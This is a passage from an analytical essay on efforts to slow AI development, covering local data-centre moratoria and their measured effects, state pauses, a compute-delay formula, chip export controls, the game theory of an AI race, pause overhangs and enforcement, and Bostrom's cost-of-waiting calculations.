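Ng's objection is much stronger against campaigners who do not believe their own message. He suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent or whether it promotes whatever will sway people at the moment. A parents' group that talks about children and asks for safer chatbots easily passes this test, but a group that wants a treaty because it fears extinction fails if it campaigns about water while thinking the water problem is trivial. The "side roads" that Sherman recommends can be honest, but only if campaigners believe what they say and tell new supporters their ultimate goal.

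## How a movement can slow AI in practice

Public support can slow AI only if it helps someone withhold something the companies need. Movements have had little direct effect on the supply of chips, money or researchers. They have stopped many data centres, because these usually need approval from officials who live nearby. A township board can refuse to rezone a field, and its members have to face the objectors at the next meeting. But local officials have no say over what OpenAI trains on the computers it already has.

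### A fight over farmland

In 2025 a developer asked Howell Township, Michigan, to rezone more than 1,000 acres, most of it vacant farmland owned by one family. Mathews (2025), in *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*, reported that the land would have become a "research and technology" zone. The developer wanted to build a $1 billion data centre there, reportedly with Meta's backing. Township officials estimated that the data centre could bring in $20 million to $30 million a year in tax, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Developer pulls rezoning request for proposed AI data center in Howell Township* (2025).

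Opponents started with the public meetings. Planet Detroit reported that hundreds of people spoke against the project at one of them, and the township's planning commission recommended that the board refuse the rezoning. On 20 November the board unanimously passed a moratorium on data centres, to last six months or until the township had written rules for them.

The moratorium did not cover the rezoning request that the board was already considering. The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025) reported that opponents thought this exception defeated the purpose. They also distrusted officials who had signed non-disclosure agreements about the project, and they began preparing a petition for a referendum.

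The developer withdrew its rezoning request just before the board was due to vote on it on 8 December. The township treasurer told trustees that the developer had withdrawn while the township worked on its regulations, according to an email quoted in WHMI's *Developers Withdraw Re-Zoning Application for Proposed Data Center in Howell Twp*.

The moratorium made the rezoning less valuable without blocking it. Even if the developer had won its vote, it would have had to wait for rules of unknown strictness and might have faced a referendum. Alchin, a resident, credited persistence, telling Planet Detroit (2025) that people "kept showing up". People from ten other communities had been in touch with the township's residents about similar projects.

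The residents' win was not permanent, because the developer could apply again and the board could waive the moratorium at any time, as The Livingston Post's *Opponents warn data center rezoning app withdrawal is ‘temporary relief’* pointed out. Local moratoria also have to be fairly short. Courts ask whether a township needs the full length of the moratorium to revise its zoning code, and they generally accept six months to a year, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). Nearby Lyon Township passed a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, too late to stop at least one project.

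Opponents in Saline, also in Michigan, failed to stop a $16 billion data centre. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reported that construction began even though the community had voted against it. By July 2026 the township had approved a tax break for the site, which is for OpenAI. The only concession that Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reports is that the tax break was much smaller than one of the companies had proposed. Elsewhere, developers have begun suing over local bans, with some early success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

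### Counting the blocked projects

Two widely quoted totals for 2025 seem to conflict. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the news site Heatmap, counted at least 25 data center projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. Heatmap valued them at more than $50 billion. Data Center Watch, a monitoring project of the company 10a Labs, counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion.

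The second count is larger mainly because it includes projects that opponents had stalled, not just those that were cancelled. If all of Heatmap's 25 were also on Data Center Watch's list, the other 23 or so, worth roughly $100 billion, would be the stalled ones. This is only approximate because the two groups compiled their lists separately. A stalled project may be under construction a few months later, so counting it with the cancelled ones exaggerates what the opponents achieved.

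Both totals were much larger in 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Counted by | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) | blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap | cancelled | not given | about $130 billion |
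| January to September | Heatmap | cancelled | not given | at least $260 billion |

The figures for April to June come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae's figures come from Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

One of the two estimates for July to September is twice the other. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) acknowledged that its dollar figures were larger than anyone else's but argued that they were probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to invest.

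It is also unclear whether the opposition is still growing. Data Center Watch's total fell by nearly half between the first quarter and the second, while Heatmap and Relae both found that cancellations rose sharply in the third. Both trends could be real if opponents delayed projects in the winter and developers gave up on them in the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in one quarter, but Data Center Watch's next count was only 843.

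Opponents also get some credit for delays that would have happened without them. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the 140 data centres that developers planned to finish in 2026 to be late. The firm blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

### State moratoria

More than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres by August 2026, and legislators in at least 15 states had proposed moratoria, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Few of the state bills were likely to pass soon. *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (Holzman, 2026) reported that only New York and Texas had statewide pauses by early September. In both states the governor imposed the pause by order, without signing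 a bill.

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in any state to pass a data centre moratorium, which Governor Mills vetoed. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and on 14 July she issued a narrower order. It pauses environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes standards, according to *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (Axios, 2026). Manufacturing, research, education and health care are exempt. The pause will end by July 2027 unless Hochul or the legislature extends it. The legislature had also passed curbs on data centres that were still awaiting Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

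New York had 39 pending applications for very large data centres, but it is a small market. The New York and New Jersey area had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

The Texas pause affected far more planned computing power. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop approving connections to the state's main electricity grid until they had audited every data centre waiting for one. The order did not affect data centres already in operation, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand.

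That is nearly half of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF has forecast for all American data centres in 2035, so developers would probably never have built much of the Texas queue. The pause may also be brief. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported that the grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December. Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported that the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November.

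Moratoria on data centres are easiest to pass in places that have few of them. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, said in August that she wanted a moratorium, but her state has almost no data centres. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications. That vote was more significant because Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centres in the world.

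### Where blocked projects go

Some blocked projects move to another place or company, which is known as displacement. In North Carolina, for example, a project that met resistance in Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, moved to rural Stokes County. The people of Matthews got what they wanted, but for someone who wants to slow AI, the only gain was whatever time the developer lost by starting again.

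Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, says in the university's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback* that developers who meet organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate". The cancellation totals cannot show how often this happens, because a project that moves and changes its name looks like one cancellation and one new proposal.

Moving a project gets harder as opposition spreads. Data Center Watch (2026) found opposition groups in every state except Hawaii, and reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that state and local governments have started to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. A developer leaving one county may find that the next has already passed a moratorium.

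Companies with enough money can also build abroad, as OpenAI showed in May 2025 when it announced a very large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. Local protests weren't the reason, because the announcement came more than a year before any American state had a moratorium. Other democracies may not be much easier to build in than the United States, since Data Center Watch now also tracks opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

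### How much time a lost data centre costs

Suppose the computing power available to frontier developers grows g-fold a year, and opponents remove a fraction f of it. Developers are left with 1 − f of what they would have had. They reach any given level d years late, where g^d × (1 − f) = 1. Solving for d gives:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The total computing power in all data centres may grow more slowly than the amount used in the largest training runs, so the table also includes lower rates.

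| Share of computing power lost | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 25% | 5 months | 3 months | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

The delays are short because computing power grows fast. If it grows fourfold a year (g = 4), a company that loses half its computing power makes up the loss in six months.

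Heatmap compared its $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest American technology companies were likely to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The ratio, almost a third, overstates the fraction of spending that opponents have removed, because $260 billion is the full cost of projects that would have taken years to build, while $800 billion is one year's spending. If developers would have spread the $260 billion evenly over four years, opponents removed $65 billion a year out of a possible $865 billion, or 7.5%. At g = 4, this is a delay of about three weeks. Even if developers would have spent it all in one year, the delay would be less than two and a half months.

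The result for 2025 is similar when measured in electricity. The 25 projects on Heatmap's list would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035.

Displacement shortens the delay only slightly if projects take a long time to move. Suppose half of the blocked projects move elsewhere. If they lost no time, the three-week delay would fall to about ten days. But if moving takes a year, the rest of the industry grows fourfold in the meantime, so a project of the original size replaces only a quarter of the share it would have provided, and the delay is still about 18 days. It would be somewhat shorter if the late data centres opened with newer, faster chips.

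The formula also assumes that opponents keep blocking the same share every year. If they removed a tenth of the industry's computing power once and then stopped, the missing capacity would be only 2.5% of the total a year later, and the delay would have shrunk from four weeks to one. A lasting reduction in growth would cause a much longer delay. If g fell from 4 to 3, developers would fall another two and a half months behind each year, or more than a year behind after five years.

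The largest omission is better algorithms. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, they have the same effect as increasing computing power another 2.8-fold each year. Combined with g = 4, this gives about 11-fold annual growth, and losing half the computing power would cause a delay of about three and a half months instead of six. But researchers need computers to find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its computing power the previous year for experiments, and far less for the final training of the models it released. A shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

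The calculation also assumes that all computing power is equally useful to frontier developers. A blocked site might have stored photographs or answered ChatGPT users' questions, and a company that is short of capacity can divert computers from its customers to its next model. If the supply of chips or transformers is what limits computing power, losing a site does not reduce it, because the company can install the same chips elsewhere. Three weeks is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much local opponents have delayed frontier development so far.

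### Does less computing power slow a developer?

No protest has yet removed enough computing power to have a visible effect on a particular model. The nearest thing to a test is the US restriction on sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which has been in place since October 2022.

The embargo on advanced chips had mixed early results. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo and had never been money. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, so the shortage of chips evidently had not kept its talented team far behind.

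R1 is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone had fewer chips. DeepSeek was following a path that OpenAI had already shown to work, whereas companies at the frontier have nobody to follow and must also pay for the experiments that fail. A chip shortage might therefore delay AI progress more if it affected the leaders than if it affected only their imitators.

A tougher restriction took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres outside China, where Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips, now need an American licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed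 sources.

If Moonshot is right, scarce computing power can slow a developer a great deal. A doubled gap would be a lasting slowdown, with the company losing about six more months every year. But this is a forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful. The forecast also concerns the loss of all such access, far more than the few per cent that local opponents have removed in the United States. The effect of the chip rule will be hard to isolate, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

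Longer gaps between releases might not slow progress by the same amount, since Moonshot could make each new model a bigger improvement. Its expectation is still more direct evidence than the formula, because the company has to plan its next model around the chips it can get.

### Slowing AI by accident

Most people who block data centres are trying to protect their water, bills and surroundings, not to delay superintelligence. Hochul gave similar reasons for New York's pause, saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The Texas audit covers water, tax breaks, power supply and ownership, but not what the AI will be able to do.

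Much of the slowing so far is therefore a by-product of campaigns against particular outcomes. Decelerationists have gained some delay from people they did not have to persuade about extinction, or even about AI. But they have little control over this delay, since a 50-megawatt limit, for example, applies to a video-streaming company as well as to a frontier developer.

Companies can also settle many of the residents' complaints without slowing down much. They can reuse cooling water and generate their own electricity so that local bills don't rise. Pennsylvania has passed what its governor called the country's "strictest guardrails" for data centres, which let developers build if they meet the state's conditions. However, a remedy for one complaint can create another. If a company builds a gas-fired power station to spare the grid, neighbours may object to it more than to the data centre.

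## How slowing can fail or backfire

Blocking a data centre delays AI too little to do much harm, even if delay is a mistake. A national pause or a treaty would have much larger effects, and critics have several reasons to think some of those effects would be bad.

### Rivals who keep going

The most familiar objection is that if one country slows down, another will build superintelligence first. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

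Carlsmith thinks that calling this race a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, makes the problem look harder than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

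To see what each side should do, one also has to say how good the surviving worlds are. As an illustration, let a world led by your own country be worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and extinction 0. If neither side rushes, the two share power in a world worth 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The results for your country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
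|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

If the rival rushes, you should rush too, because 0.35 is more than 0.20. But if the rival holds back, so should you, because rushing alone would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning isn't worth that much added risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each side expects. With these numbers, you should hold back if you think there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will. Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will betray it can cause that betrayal.

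The incentive to hold back would be even stronger if, when both sides rushed, both systems got built and each could independently kill everyone. The chance of extinction would then be 80%, and rushing against a rushing rival would be worth only about 0.15, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

They could also be much worse, most obviously if one side denies the danger. If the rival's leaders put the chance of extinction at 1% no matter who builds the technology, they value racing alone at 0.99 and mutual restraint at only 0.74. They will race whatever you do, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Your best reply is to race as well, which leads to a 55% chance of extinction.

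Hatred of the rival has a similar effect. If you think a world led by the rival would be no better than extinction, a shared world is worth 0.5 to you and mutual restraint 0.45, so you would rather race alone, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. People usually value a rival's victory so low because they fear permanent authoritarian rule, a fear Carlsmith thinks AI safety campaigners have been too quick to dismiss.

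A leader can also take the risk seriously and still race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. If winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, racing alone at 25% risk is worth 0.75. Mutual restraint would be worth no more than that to a leader who valued a shared world at 0.75 or less, even if it removed the danger. Restraint would be more attractive only to a leader who thought extinction so much worse than second place that they valued a shared world at, say, 0.95.

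Roussel and colleagues reach compatible results with a more general model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two countries are nearly level, they are most tempted to cut corners, and a race may be the only stable outcome. When one is far ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up. Restraint gets easier as countries fear greater harm from losing control, as the winner's advantage shrinks, and as countries become less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but they think growing alarm is creating more. Recent progress in AI probably has mixed effects, because it makes the danger more vivid but also makes it easier to believe that someone can win.

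Countries that agreed to stop would still have to detect cheating. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to find, but a small team improving algorithms is not. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rogue project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. With 1%, it would need about four and a half years. The Soviet Union set a bad precedent by running a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite a treaty banning such weapons. Carlsmith therefore thinks a large coalition could enforce restraint for a few years, but seriously doubts it could do so for decades.

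### A sudden jump afterwards

A pause can also cause problems when it ends. If a government bans large training runs but companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, these unused gains accumulate, which is known as an overhang. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and company safety policies, warns that ending such a ban could bring extremely fast progress and a fiercer international race.

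If developers' computing power grows fourfold a year during a two-year ban on large training runs, they will have 16 times as much at the end. If better algorithms also halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, each chip will do the work that eight did before. The first model trained after the ban could therefore use 128 times as much effective computing power as the last one trained before it.

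Without the ban, developers would have reached the same point through several generations of models. The ban removes those intermediate generations, though it doesn't make the final model any stronger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 100 times today's effective computing power. Without a ban, developers would get there in just under two years. With it, they would get there almost as soon as the ban ended, so there would be almost no delay. Safety researchers would also have learned much less, because they would have had nothing newer than today's models to study.

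Defenders of a pause can answer that the size of the jump depends on what else stops or slows. The jump would be eightfold if the supply of chips also stopped growing, and less than threefold if, in addition, algorithms improved at half their usual speed. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause substantially reduces work on AI and the computing power available for experiments. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not train new models on them, though they would still want some to serve customers. A data-centre moratorium is better designed in this respect than a ban on training, because it stops computers from accumulating.

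Governments could also lift the limits gradually, or tighten limits on computing power as algorithms improve. But limits that kept tightening would eventually apply to ordinary computers. In the worst case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

### Who enforces the pause

Stopping everyone might require an enforcer with frightening powers. Carlsmith thinks rival countries would find it much harder to submit to a neutral regulator than companies within one country would. International inspectors might need to see an American model's most valuable secrets to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would assume that any Chinese inspectors were passing them on. He therefore fears that restraint would lead to a single merged project or one dominant state.

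A long pause would also have to cover research. Carlsmith says that being confident nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require much scarier surveillance than monitoring chips would. Enforcement might ultimately depend on cyberattacks or air strikes. He considers having countries build approved data centres where their rivals could easily hit them, so that each side could retaliate if the agreement broke down. This might deter cheating, but it could also start a war.

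Bostrom points out that if a government stops civilian AI development but exempts national security, development moves into the armed forces, where there is less outside scrutiny and where powerful AI could help someone stage a coup. A global ban with no exemptions would avoid this, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue, so a temporary ban could more easily become permanent.

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company spends its lead on safety work and resumes development when a competitor catches up. Such a pause needs no inspection or enforcement, and it ends by itself. But it would be short, because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

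One reply to these worries is that a race also concentrates power, in whichever company or country wins. Carlsmith notes that even governments unconvinced by extinction risk might join a pause to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The designers of a pause could also divide oversight among several bodies whose powers expire on a set date.

How much power an enforcer needs depends largely on how long the pause lasts. For a few years, governments could rely mostly on controlling the chip supply, which depends on a small number of companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. After that, improved algorithms would make small clusters dangerous, so inspectors would need to search many more places. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of decades than against one of two or three years.

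### Whether delay produces care

People could waste even a fair, well-enforced pause. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a 2025 essay for Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that campaigners have never explained why going slower would lead to wiser decisions. He thinks American government is getting worse, and that Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If the decline continues, a delay of five or ten years would leave the decision to less competent people. A long enough delay might last until institutions recover, but campaigners can't predict when that will happen or when superintelligence will arrive.

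Landau-Taylor expects campaigners' warnings about AI to backfire. If they persuade the US government that AI will decide the future of humanity, he thinks it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies. He cites what happened when the same people warned Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI helped inspire the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor would prefer that people worried about AI work on repairing regulators, universities and companies, because those repairs would help whenever superintelligence came.

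This history is embarrassing for the campaigners, but it is about warnings, and people can give warnings without asking for delay. His prediction about the military has not been properly tested, because the main American laws on frontier AI so far have come from the states, which do not run weapons programmes.

The best reply to Landau-Taylor's main argument is that much of the time gained by slowing is meant for technical research. Carlsmith observes that technical knowledge rarely gets worse over time, whereas the distribution of power easily could. If researchers find a reliable way to control a model, the method remains known even under a badly run government, although that government may fail to make companies use it. Landau-Taylor's objection is stronger against people who want delay so that institutions or morals can improve, as in the case for decades of delay in the letter to effective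 altruists.

Institutions don't always decline, either. Since Landau-Taylor wrote his essay, California has passed a law on frontier AI, and Illinois has added the independent audits that California's law lacked. Both states acted without a slowdown, so their laws are only weak evidence that a slowdown would produce better ones. Landau-Taylor also saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, which is much harder to defend now that AI is helping to build its own successors. If superintelligence is near, his own remedy would probably come too late, because nobody can repair the universities in a couple of years.

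*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a more precise account of how a pause can waste time. In its model, safety knowledge S changes at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) × y − d × (dF/dt) × S

Here F is how capable AI is, y is the research effort, and σ(F) is how much researchers learn from a given effort, which may rise as models improve. The last term is the knowledge that becomes obsolete as capabilities grow. If d, the rate of obsolescence, is ln 2, half of what researchers know stops being useful with each unit of progress. Only an eighth is left after three units, so research done three units before the end has to produce eight times as much knowledge to be as valuable as research done at the end.

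This favours pausing late, but a late pause does nothing to reduce the risk in earlier stages. In one of the model's cases, starting a pause at the "Automated Coder" stage cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and starting later doesn't lower it further. Whether a delay is wasted therefore depends heavily on its timing, even if the researchers work equally hard throughout.

### The people who die waiting

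Even a pause that worked perfectly would delay whatever good superintelligence could do. Bostrom makes the most detailed case for this objection. By his simplest calculation, launching superintelligence would be worth up to a 97% risk of killing everyone, but only if the alternative is never to launch. His assumptions also imply when to stop waiting, which is more useful for judging a pause.

With an average of 40 years left, about one person in 40 dies during a year of waiting and loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. In return, people get another year of ordinary life and a safer launch. If p is the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate λ, the costs and benefits of waiting are equal when

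35(1 − p) = 1 + 1,400 × λ × p

The left side is the expected loss from deaths while waiting, and the right side is the year gained plus the benefit of the lower risk. Waiting is worthwhile only while p is above the value that solves the equation. The table lists this value alongside some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
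|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, where safety research makes very slow progress, launching scores better in the model than waiting, even if the launch is more likely than not to kill everyone. This is because waiting would hardly reduce the risk, and people would die of other causes in the meantime.

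The best wait is fairly stable when safety research is fast. If the risk starts at 80% and halves every year, the best wait stays between about four and five years even if people value the near future more than the distant future, prefer not to gamble with their lives, or expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good. When research is slow, small changes in the assumptions can change the best wait by decades. If the risk falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait in the top right of the table from 14 years to 76. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait drops to 27 years.

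The result also depends on how many people die each year. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% instead of Bostrom's 2.5%, the table's wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from about nine years to 20. Twenty years is probably an overestimate, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest calculation would be 33% instead of 97%.

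Another reader shared Carlsmith's objection that the calculation leaves out future generations. The reader told Bostrom that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the perspective behind the calculation all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. A different reader defended him by citing a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. The study does not show that Bostrom's assumption is right, but the assumption may be closer to ordinary opinion than his critics think.

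Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he is alarmed that policymakers might take Bostrom's paper literally. Supporters of a pause would also be deciding for people who might die waiting, so in fairness they should want consent too. But a pause would be easier to reverse than building superintelligence, since a majority that regretted the pause could end it.

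Bostrom supports a short pause at the right moment and does not think his results justify rushing in every case. His models leave out most of the ways a real pause could go wrong.

### Backlash and labels

Efforts to slow AI development can backfire politically. Bostrom's list of ways this could happen includes a pause that comes so early that people refuse a later one, warnings that lose credibility when no catastrophe follows, and companies that respond to calls for a pause by playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers. It also includes supporters turning to violence and attitudes becoming so polarised that nobody can pass a sensible law. He calls these outcomes "quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

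There is some evidence against the fear that a false alarm will discredit later warnings. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, the companies ignored it, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, Amodei supported a slower pace, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies wanted the means to slow down, and members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. The failed demand evidently did not make the subject taboo. A pause that took effect and later seemed pointless might do more damage, because people would have made sacrifices for it.

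The evidence on polarisation is mixed. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 found a wide gap between the parties, but majorities of both thought AI was developing too fast. Opposition to data centres also comes from both parties. The poll doesn't show whether campaigning widened or narrowed the gap.

A different objection, from a commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, a blog post about the debate over AI risk, is that mass movements are hard to direct and AI risk probably needs very specific solutions. The record so far supports this. The movement's largest crowds have protested against data centres, and its clearest victories are pauses in construction that have delayed frontier AI by a few weeks at most.

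Opponents also try to discredit campaigners with labels. Landau-Taylor calls them "AI Doomers" throughout his essay, though he says that their opponents coined the name, that many of them find it somewhat offensive, and that he regrets being rude. He also compares them to religious and revolutionary movements that expected the end of the world. Before he endorsed a slower pace, Amodei also used "doomers" and complained about sensational social media accounts and language that sounded like religion or science fiction. Häggström asked how anyone could discuss Amodei's own ambition, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", without sounding like science fiction.

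Campaigners sometimes make it easier for opponents to label a peaceful movement extreme, as John Sherman did when he talked about burning down AI laboratories. But such anecdotes do not show that these labels have reduced public support for slowing AI.

Campaigners who drop the demand for a pause may still face a backlash, since those who oppose particular outcomes get similar treatment. Landau-Taylor describes people worried about misinformation and biased algorithms as would-be censors, and compares Hollywood's unions to dockworkers who insist on inefficient human labour. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have applied to chatbot rules as well as any attempt to slow development.

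### What each objection counts against

| Objection | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Forgone benefits | Any slowdown of useful AI, and more strongly the longer it lasts |
| Stalled or badly timed safety work | Any slowdown whose purpose is safety, unless research continues and stays relevant |
| Rivals who keep going | A one-sided slowdown, or an agreement that nobody can check |
| Overhang | A pause that lets chips and algorithms pile up and then ends suddenly |
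| Concentrated power | A long or strictly enforced international pause |
| Declining institutions | Slowdowns and outcome-based rules alike |
| Backlash and bad drafting | Slowdowns and outcome-based rules alike |

Forgone benefits are the only objection that applies to every slowdown, and even they may be small if the pause is short or exempts useful, harmless AI. The objection that safety work would stall applies almost as widely. A pause that stops safety research is useless to someone who wants time for that research, but the loss matters less to someone who wants time for workers to organise.

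Outcome-based rules share more of these problems than their supporters usually admit. A government too incompetent to use a pause well would also struggle to write a good law on chatbots. Bostrom's worry about "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms while the real risks continue, applies to transparency laws at least as well as to a halt. Outcome-based rules can also be one-sided, since an expensive audit required only of American companies would give foreign rivals a small advantage.

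The objections about rivals and concentrated power are hard to answer together. A country can slow down alone without a global enforcer, but it may lose the race to a rival, and a pause that binds everyone needs inspectors and perhaps the threat of force. A pause of a year or two that both the United States and China joined would reduce both problems. Inspectors could rely mainly on counting chips, and the pause would probably end before a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power caught up.

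## Demands that tie the pace to a condition

Some campaigners want AI development to stop only if a condition is met, or only until one is met. These demands combine the two strategies, since the halt slows development and the condition usually concerns an outcome, such as AI that people can control. Anyone carrying out such a demand would need to know what starts the halt, which work stops, what ends the halt and who decides whether the condition is met. Supporters of the four best-known demands have settled some of these points and left others open.

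| Demand | What starts the halt | What stops | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if the others do | Every other major company credibly pausing | Work on new frontier models | Left open | Left open |
| Pause at a danger sign | A model failing a safety test | Work on more capable models | Evidence that the danger is under control | Whoever runs the tests |
| No superintelligence until it is safe | Governments agreeing to a ban | Work towards superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Left open in the public statement; a council led by the US and China in the draft treaty |
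| No data centres until Congress legislates | The bill becoming law | Construction of new data centres | A comprehensive law on AI | Congress |

### Pause if the others do

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in September 2025. Trazzi's opening statement, published as *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, called on the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race to artificial general intelligence. The strikers' demand of Google was narrower. According to Understanding AI, they wanted the company to commit to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop.

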